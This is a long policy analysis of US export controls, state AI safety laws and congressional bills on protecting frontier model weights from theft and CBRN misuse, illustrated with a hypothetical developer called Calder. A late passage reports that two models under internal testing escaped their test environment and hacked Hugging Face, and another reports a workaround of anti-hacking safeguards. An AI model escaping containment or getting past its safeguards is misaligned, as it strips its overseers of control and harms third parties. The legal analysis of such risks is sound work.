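Suppose Calder wanted to keep a copy of its weights in India, which was not on the list, to serve customers there faster. It would have been unlikely to get a licence to give the weights to an Indian cloud company. It could have used its own data centre or an American provider's, but only after making sure the site had the required security measures. Executive Order 14110 had not imposed this requirement. But Calder would not have had to protect the spare copy on its office server in the United States, because it wasn't exporting that copy.

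The rule also addressed two ways around the control. It covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and it included a warning to American cloud companies that if they trained a controlled model for the local subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country, the weights might well be passed to the parent company.

Open weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. The entry also did not cover an open model that a developer had trained further, provided the additional training stayed within a limit of at least 2 × 10^25 operations.

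The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. Open models were only some months behind by late 2026, so the control would have covered only the newest closed models. But the rule compared models by their combined scores on widely used benchmarks. It could therefore have exempted a closed model that was mediocre at mathematics and programming but unusually good with pathogens, even though a weapon maker would have had good reason to steal it.

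### The part that weapons played

The bureau gave four dangers as reasons for the rule: help with weapons of mass destruction, military and intelligence uses, hacking, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. To illustrate the weapons danger, it described a model, trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, that gives non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice. It also cited the Homeland Security study that the 2023 order had commissioned, which found that AI may lower the barriers to such weapons for states as well as non-state actors.

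The Bureau of Industry and Security linked this danger to theft more directly than the 2023 order had. It noted that safeguards against weapons use are easier to remove when someone has the weights, and that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could have the model's full abilities permanently.

Training compute, not weapons capability, determined which models the entry covered. The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations, partly for practical reasons. Smaller models had already "shown concerning capabilities", in its words, but their weights were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. The bureau therefore chose a level above which a control might still work, which could be well above the level at which models became dangerous.

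The bureau formally based the entry on regional stability, adding anti-terrorism as a ground for Iran, North Korea and Syria. It did not use the control list's separate grounds for chemical and biological weapons and for nuclear proliferation. Officials were to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

### On the books until November 2026

No developer had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The security measures for weights abroad were not due until January 2026.

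Accounts differ on what the announcement did to the entry. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the rule as rescinded from the day of the announcement. Thirteen months later, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) described the entry as merely unenforced.

Reddie was right. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that Commerce had published two versions of its announcement. In one it "announced" a rescission, and in the other it "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only started the process and that the rule's text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was legally in effect and that refusing to enforce a whole rule amounts to making a new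 one, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed 4E091 from the control list through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies in restricted countries from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere, and doesn't mention weights. The entry was law for 22 months, but nobody enforced it. No entry on the list now appears to name model weights, so a developer can probably send them to most countries without a licence, subject to embargoes and to rules about particular users and uses.

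### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still technically law, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. He sent it because someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept people from using the models for hacking. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

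Entry 4E091 would have been little use for this purpose, because it left internet access alone and exempted the foreign employees of American companies.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what standard Commerce had applied. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same ability, and what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the restriction.

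In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. Sobhan reported that Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June.

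Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the bureau's decision at a House hearing in July. He said the bureau had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had reviewed the decision, and Kessler said none had to. When asked what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

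### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce's power over the weights themselves is fairly secure, because emailing the file abroad sends technology out of the country. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreigner direct access to the weights inside the United States is probably a deemed export, which requires a "release" of controlled technology or source code.

But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which usually stay on a server in the United States. They send a question and get an answer. Lutnick's letter treated this as an export too, although the bureau's past statements suggest otherwise. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export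 if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks it.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. It would be odd to give more weight to the mere possibility of distillation.

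It is also unclear exactly what the letter controlled. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter restricted the models themselves, which Commerce had never done before, and did not identify the items for which they would be required.

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence use some factual basis, but it found no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners.

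The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether the department had first completed the interagency process and public notice required by the statute's next paragraph. Kessler answered in July that, in the bureau's practice, is-informed letters don't necessarily get the same review as licences. He didn't explain in that answer why section 4817 would allow a shorter process.

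Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal technology platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, took the dispute to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has excluded from the president's emergency sanctions powers. These arguments make sense because the Act exempts export decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily face, so a challenger has a better chance arguing that the department had no power to act at all.

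The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week after Legion sued. This ended the harm Legion wanted the court to stop, so the court may never decide whether access is an export.

Under current law, the critics seem to have the better case about access. That matters less for theft than for selling AI, because a thief takes the weights themselves, and the department's authority is strongest over weights.

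### The same powers and a biological risk

If Commerce learned that Calder's model could help beginners make a biological weapon and wanted to send Calder a letter like the one Anthropic received, it would have better legal grounds than it had in June. Section 744.4 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of use in chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, so the bureau would not have to stretch a provision about the spies of a few countries to cover everyone. Section 744.2 has a similar clause for nuclear weapons.

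Another provision, section 744.6, might even avoid the problem of access. It restricts how Americans may support foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including by providing services. The bureau could argue that answering a foreign customer's questions about a pathogen is such a service, whether or not anything is exported.

However, these provisions depend on how people are likely to use the item, and a test result like Calder's shows only what the model can do. Commerce would have to argue that releasing such a model publicly makes misuse likely enough. That argument seems strong for a model that would enable a beginner to build a biological weapon. It would be weaker for a model that helps only specialists, unless officials could point to a particular foreign programme that wanted it.

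Under a third approach, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter concerned whole models and never identified such an item. The bureau could easily identify one in biology, because the control list already includes particular pathogens and toxins, laboratory equipment, and the technology for producing them. The bureau added two kinds of advanced biotechnology equipment to the list in January 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

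If Calder's model gave a customer in another country unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen, Calder might have exported controlled technology even without a letter from Commerce. The regulations don't cover published information, so an answer copied from a textbook would not count. This exclusion fits the idea of uplift, which also discounts help that is already publicly available.

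This theory would do little to protect the weights if it covered only the model's answers, since Calder could comply by filtering them. A lawyer could argue that a file from which anyone can extract those instructions also contains the controlled technology. Sending the weights abroad would then need a licence because of the information they contain about the pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. One obvious difficulty is that neither the developer nor the bureau can list all the information a model contains, so they could find out only by testing for it.

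Mayer Brown suggests that a more orderly way to control the models that worried Commerce in June would be to publish technical criteria in a holding category that the control list reserves for new items. The same method could work for biology. Developers would then know the criteria for control, which Anthropic had not known. But the bureau would need a measure of uplift that it could defend in public, and in late 2026 NIST was still consulting on how to measure it.

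Is-informed letters have another weakness for CBRN risks. No other department had to approve the June letter, so a letter about a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could go out without the Energy Department's agreement. When members of the House asked who had assessed the Anthropic models, Kessler cited CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. A developer that voluntarily submits a model without safeguards to CAISI's biology tests is therefore showing it to the department that can restrict its sale.

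### What export law could require inside the United States

Commerce could use a letter to deal with the copy on Calder's office server, but only indirectly. It could forbid Calder to give any foreigner access to the model, then offer to lift the ban once Calder deleted the spare copy, let fewer employees read the files and required a second person to approve each use. Something like this may have happened in June, since Anthropic made security commitments before it regained its customers.

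Deemed exports give the department more direct control over what happens inside a company. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off access for some of its own staff, even in its own offices. But the rule restricts people based on their nationality rather than on whether they need access and have been vetted, as a good security rule would. The letter would have shut out even a carefully vetted Canadian researcher. The earlier Entry 4E091 was too permissive. It exempted the foreign employees of American companies, so all six hundred people at Calder could have kept their access to the weights.

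Carelessness is harder to punish under export law. If hackers copied the file from the office server to a computer abroad, they would have taken it out of the country, and Calder probably would not have exported anything. Commerce could have a stronger case if Calder had knowingly left the file open to foreign nationals who needed a licence, but the offence would still be giving them access, and the poor security would only be evidence of it.

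The department's leverage also depends on how much a developer relies on foreign employees and customers. Anthropic had both, from many countries, and had to shut down two models completely, so it had strong reasons to agree to whatever would end the restriction. A developer with only American employees and customers would lose little by refusing the department's terms and could keep its weights on an office server.

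## 2024 to 2026: state laws that join weapons catastrophe to the security of unreleased weights

A state can regulate a server inside its borders without treating anything as an export. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to secure them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that address CBRN catastrophe and the protection of weights together, but all three let the developer decide how strong that protection should be.

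### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Its list of "critical harms" began with a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to put "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections in place before it started training. These had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually a state's hackers, that breaks into an organisation's systems and stays there.

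Compute and cost determined which developers had to secure their weights, and how much they had to do depended on the model's risks. Calder kept a copy of its weights on an office server, and six hundred people could read the files, so it would have had trouble calling its protections reasonable.

The bill would also have required a developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning that someone had stolen its weights, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, that is up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million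 for each later one. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order changes, which might have included deleting Calder's spare copy.

The forum post *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called the clause on sophisticated attackers the bill's biggest flaw, and argued that the bill's controls would make American companies less productive and help their Chinese competitors. The bill required only reasonable protection, so a company that lost its weights to a determined intelligence service, which no company can promise to keep out, could have pointed to its good defences in court. The harder problem was that nobody knew what protection a judge would consider reasonable against a foreign government. The bill required a state agency to publish guidance by January 2027, with the approval of a new board that would include an expert in CBRN weapons.

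### From the veto to a law about transparency

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over the state bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The criticism is fair for biology, but it also applies to the law Newsom signed a year later, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no lower one for biological models.

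The veto had a greater effect on what developers would have to do. Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the group's final report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 with no requirement for reasonable cybersecurity.

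### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

Under the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The developer must contribute materially to that harm through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. In that incident, the model must have given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

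Because the law includes the word "storage," leaving a dangerous model's weights where a thief can copy them could itself legally count as a catastrophic risk, even if the developer never sells the model.

The 2023 executive order's example was about help for non-experts, but "expert-level assistance" most naturally describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. It would cover coaching a novice as well as a virologist could, and also giving a government scientist a useful new idea. This suits the threat of theft by nation-states better than the order's wording did, though it may leave out basic coaching that would still help beginners.

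SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that a free Chinese model gives the same answers. This rule is sensible for assessing what a model might do, but less helpful for deciding which weights to guard, since a weapon maker gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download one that gives the same answers.

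### A standard that the developer writes

The law's main requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its measures against catastrophic risk, and how it stops anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

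SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The word describes the weights, so the clause should cover a model that is already on sale as long as customers never receive its weights. If the clause covered only models not yet on sale, a developer could stop protecting the weights on launch day.

Because SB 53 mentions internal parties, it covers disgruntled engineers as well as foreign hackers. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so protecting weights is legally a measure against catastrophes that include CBRN attacks. No federal order has connected weight security to CBRN risk as closely. But SB 53 does not require a developer to increase security when a model crosses one of the company's own weapons thresholds, so a developer could describe a single level of protection for everything it trains.

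Suppose Calder has $2 billion in revenue and its lawyers draft two versions of the clause on weights. The first promises that Calder keeps weights only on monitored servers and that a second employee approves each use. The second promises "access controls appropriate to the sensitivity of our models". Either might satisfy the law. The office server violates the first version, and AGORA's text allows a penalty for that, but under the second the Attorney General would have to argue about the meaning of "appropriate".

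So a developer that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones, but it can weaken those promises later. If Calder adopted the first draft and found it inconvenient, it could publish a weaker framework with a justification within 30 days of the change, and the office copy would then be lawful.

Publication is supposed to encourage companies to improve their security. Under Executive Order 14110, only officials would have read about Calder's six hundred employees and their passwords. A company that had to put this on its website would probably fix the problem first. But SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Redaction keeps useful details from thieves, but it also lets a company hide an embarrassing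 weakness. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted text on request, but SB 53 has no such clause.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a law should let the state act against companies that fail to protect the public, and let agencies turn good industry practice into minimum standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the case for California's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, and that companies have much of the expertise. The state should therefore let companies design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and check it.

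The Carnegie argument is persuasive for tests of weapons capability, where the science is unsettled. It is weaker for basic security, because no more evidence is needed to show that a company should keep few copies of a dangerous file and let few people read it.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet injured or killed anyone.

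This is hard to justify, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so an early report need not embarrass the company or alert the thief. California has long required companies to notify people whose personal data hackers have taken, even if no one has used the data for fraud. A company may therefore have to report the theft of a customer list sooner than the theft of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

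The same law's whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly, also counting thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose jobs involve the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't widen the duty to report. A security engineer at Calder would probably qualify for protection. If the framework promised that no stray copies existed, the engineer could tell the Attorney General about the office server, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

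Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers can face a penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is probably less than good security costs, so the threat is mostly to the company's reputation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required reasonable cybersecurity protections, which Americans for Responsible Innovation praised. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the compromise of a model's weights was a reportable incident if there was demonstrable evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties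 as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies most of California's text. It no longer requires reasonable protection, and a theft of weights now counts only if someone dies or is injured.

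Some differences remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which should make Calder's vaguer draft riskier. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably demand fuller descriptions of weight security. It is much less clear whether it could set a minimum level of security, because the act contains none for the rules to implement.

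Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. Its clause on weights and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's. It adds a yearly audit requirement, the first of its kind in the country according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

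The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and grants access to unredacted material. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the company's own framework, and the company publishes a redacted copy. These audits would be the first regular legal check in the three states on whether a company does what it promises about its weights. An auditor could find Calder's office server and record it as a deviation from the first draft. If Calder had published the second draft, the auditor might have little to object to, because the audit measures compliance and the law sets no minimum standard of security.

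| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Weapons clause | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
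| Weight security clause | Published framework describes practices for unreleased weights; company must follow it | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days; theft of weights counts only after death or injury | Within 72 hours; same condition | Within 72 hours; same condition |
| Audits | None required by SB 53 | None | Every year, by an independent auditor |
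| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### One theft under three laws

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws fully apply, Calder operates in all three states and is about to release a new model. Its testers have found that, without safeguards, the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Calder's security staff then discover that somebody copied the weights from the office server a week earlier.

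Nobody has been hurt, so Calder doesn't have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, because a thief now has a model that can help make a weapon. The original RAISE Act probably would have too. None of the three states' laws requires Calder to call the FBI, though most companies in its position surely would.

The states may still be able to penalise Calder for the server. If its framework promised that such copies didn't exist, Calder has broken that promise in all three states and could owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total. If the framework contained only the vaguer promise, Calder might owe nothing. The states would also have to find out about the copy. A protected employee might tell officials in California or Illinois, but New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of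 its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Illinois auditor might discover the copy later in the year.

Calder can then release the model as planned. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. It may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not safely write that its weights were secure. The laws don't expressly require it to mention the theft.

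Eight months later, someone uses the stolen copy to make a toxin, and three people fall ill. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so Calder must report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. These deadlines start only when Calder knows its model was involved or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe it was. The thief ran the copy on other machines, so Calder has no records to check and may first hear of the connection from the police. By then, state officials will learn little from the reports that investigators don't already know. If Calder had reported the theft in March, officials could have looked for the thief or warned companies that sell DNA.

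### SB 53 in its first year

Some developers had already written voluntary policies that tie weight security to CBRN thresholds. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said the framework covered CBRN threats and the protection of weights. A company that breaks such a commitment in its framework can face a penalty, which is an improvement on a voluntary policy. How much detail a framework needs remains unsettled, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* still listed this among the design choices facing California.

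As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty from any developer. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. It will probably list no thefts of weights, but because of the injury requirement, that will be poor evidence that none took place.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California concluded that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The law counts a model's escape from control, like the theft of weights, as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI disclosed it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

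In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. Some of these measures would also stop human thieves. But the serious incidents OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for were those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information, so they would not include a person quietly copying Calder's weights.

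California changed its approach to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the laws as creating a state-recognised framework for AI audits, including independent verification organisations. These organisations could eventually examine developers' promises about their weights.

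### The federal effort to override the states

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold federal money, which IAPP identifies as broadband funding, from states whose AI laws conflicted with the administration's policy. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and state procurement. The order made no exception for laws about catastrophic risk or weapons.

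The order can't repeal state laws. They stay in force unless Congress overrides them, a valid federal rule conflicts with them, or a court strikes them down. The task force's most obvious arguments, both of which appear in the order, are that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

The second argument looks weak against the clauses on weights, because no federal rule sets security requirements for weights that a company keeps in the United States. The first is more serious, since a framework written for California will also govern servers in Texas. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, so effects outside the state are not enough on their own to invalidate a law.

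Despite the threat, Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act seven months later. The three states' laws are similar, which weakens the common complaint that companies face conflicting state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. A developer that writes one detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet most of the requirements in all three.

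The disagreement with Washington continued through 2026. WilmerHale reports that executives from the leading AI companies met Trump in September, as Newsom was deciding on the last of that year's AI bills, and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation. In early December, SB 53 was still in force and Congress had not overridden any of the three laws, though some federal bills would override them.

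Each state law lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports, so a federal reporting rule would not release Calder from its published promises about its weights in those states unless Congress also overrode that part of the law.

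## 2024 to 2026: bills in Congress that tie weapons capability to model security

Congress could require developers to protect the weights of dangerous models to a government-set standard, which neither presidential orders nor state laws have done. Five senators proposed such a requirement in December 2024. Two years later, Congress had enacted only a much weaker measure, a section of the 2026 defence act that directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on preventing the theft of AI. The section doesn't bind developers or mention CBRN weapons.

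### Federal standards for weights, with daily fines

Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024, with Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee CBRN and hacking risks from the largest models.

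Section 7 required the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards to protect model weights. Section 8 required developers to implement those standards and report to the new office on how they were doing so. The office could fine a company up to $1 million a day for violating any requirement of the act. If the standards had banned unmonitored copies of weights, the copy on Calder's office server could have cost the company up to $365 million over a year.

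This is the strongest duty to secure weights in any of the federal bills, though section 7 gave CISA no deadline for the standards. The bill did set a one-year deadline for its rules on red-teaming and on checking foreign customers' identities.

S. 5616 tied its definition of a covered model to weapons more loosely than the bill's findings suggest. A covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, be "accessible to users in the United States", and be either general-purpose or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or hacking. None of these conditions depends on whether the model can help anyone make a weapon. The clause on specialised models would also have had little effect, because the largest biological models with known training compute are around 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the threshold.

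Weapons capability would have affected the definition only later. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have had to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on the CBRN or cyber risks that AI models could pose.

The definition's wording about accessibility might also exclude a model that only its developer's staff can use, even though a thief would want its weights. A court could avoid this by counting the staff as users, which seems the more sensible reading.

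The bill was better on testing. It required a developer to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results before releasing a covered model. The evaluation's baseline was a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to any covered frontier model, whereas Executive Order 14110 had not specified a baseline. A developer therefore could not have excused a new model because an earlier covered model was nearly as dangerous. The bill didn't specify whether the person was a beginner or an expert.

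The office could take up to 90 days to review a model and could prohibit its release if the risks were "insufficiently mitigated". Publishing the weights counted as a release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

A bad result could therefore stop a launch, but it would not by itself have raised the level of security required of the developer. The review also counted safeguards against dangerous outputs in a model's favor, so a model could pass because it refused to discuss pathogens, even though a thief could train those refusals away. The 2023 order's definition had avoided this mistake by treating a model as dangerous regardless of its safeguards. CISA could have corrected this by writing stricter standards for models that were dangerous without their safeguards, but the bill didn't require it to.

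The sponsors cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from AI, but they also wanted to avoid shutting out new companies. The power to block releases was the hardest part to reconcile with that aim, because a developer that failed the first review could wait another 90 days for a second one, and a small company might not survive the delay. The security duty would have been much less of a burden, since Calder can delete a spare copy of its weights without delaying a launch.

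The bill lapsed about two weeks after Romney introduced it, when that Congress ended and he left the Senate.

### A definition based on what a thief would gain

Representatives Darin LaHood, John Moolenaar, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, H.R. 3919, on 11 June 2025. It had a better definition than the Romney bill but imposed no duty on developers.

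The bill was about "covered AI technologies", which it defined as advanced AI systems so capable that the NSA's director judges they would be a "grave national security threat" if stolen. Its first example was AI that can "match or exceed human expert performance" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Other examples included hacking, autonomy, persuasion and self-improvement.

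This definition fits the threat of theft better than any other in a federal bill or order. It is based on the harm that would follow if someone stole the system, so refusals and filters don't affect whether a system qualifies. It also refers to expert performance, which is roughly what a foreign weapons programme would want. A model that could only help beginners with standard techniques might not qualify, although the director could still include it because expert performance is only an example.

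The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending these technologies. The agency would have had to identify weak points in data centres and at developers, the components that would help a thief most, and which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement. For those levels, it would have had to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government environment, with protections for weights and security clearances for staff.

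This request is unusual because it amounts to planning for a time when private companies can't protect their models alone. However, the bill stated that the clause on government involvement did not authorize or require any regulation or enforcement.

The playbook was meant to defend against states and "other highly resourced actors". It covered their use of insiders, so its advice would have helped against an engineer working for a foreign government. It was not meant for employees acting out of spite, though many of the same precautions would apply.

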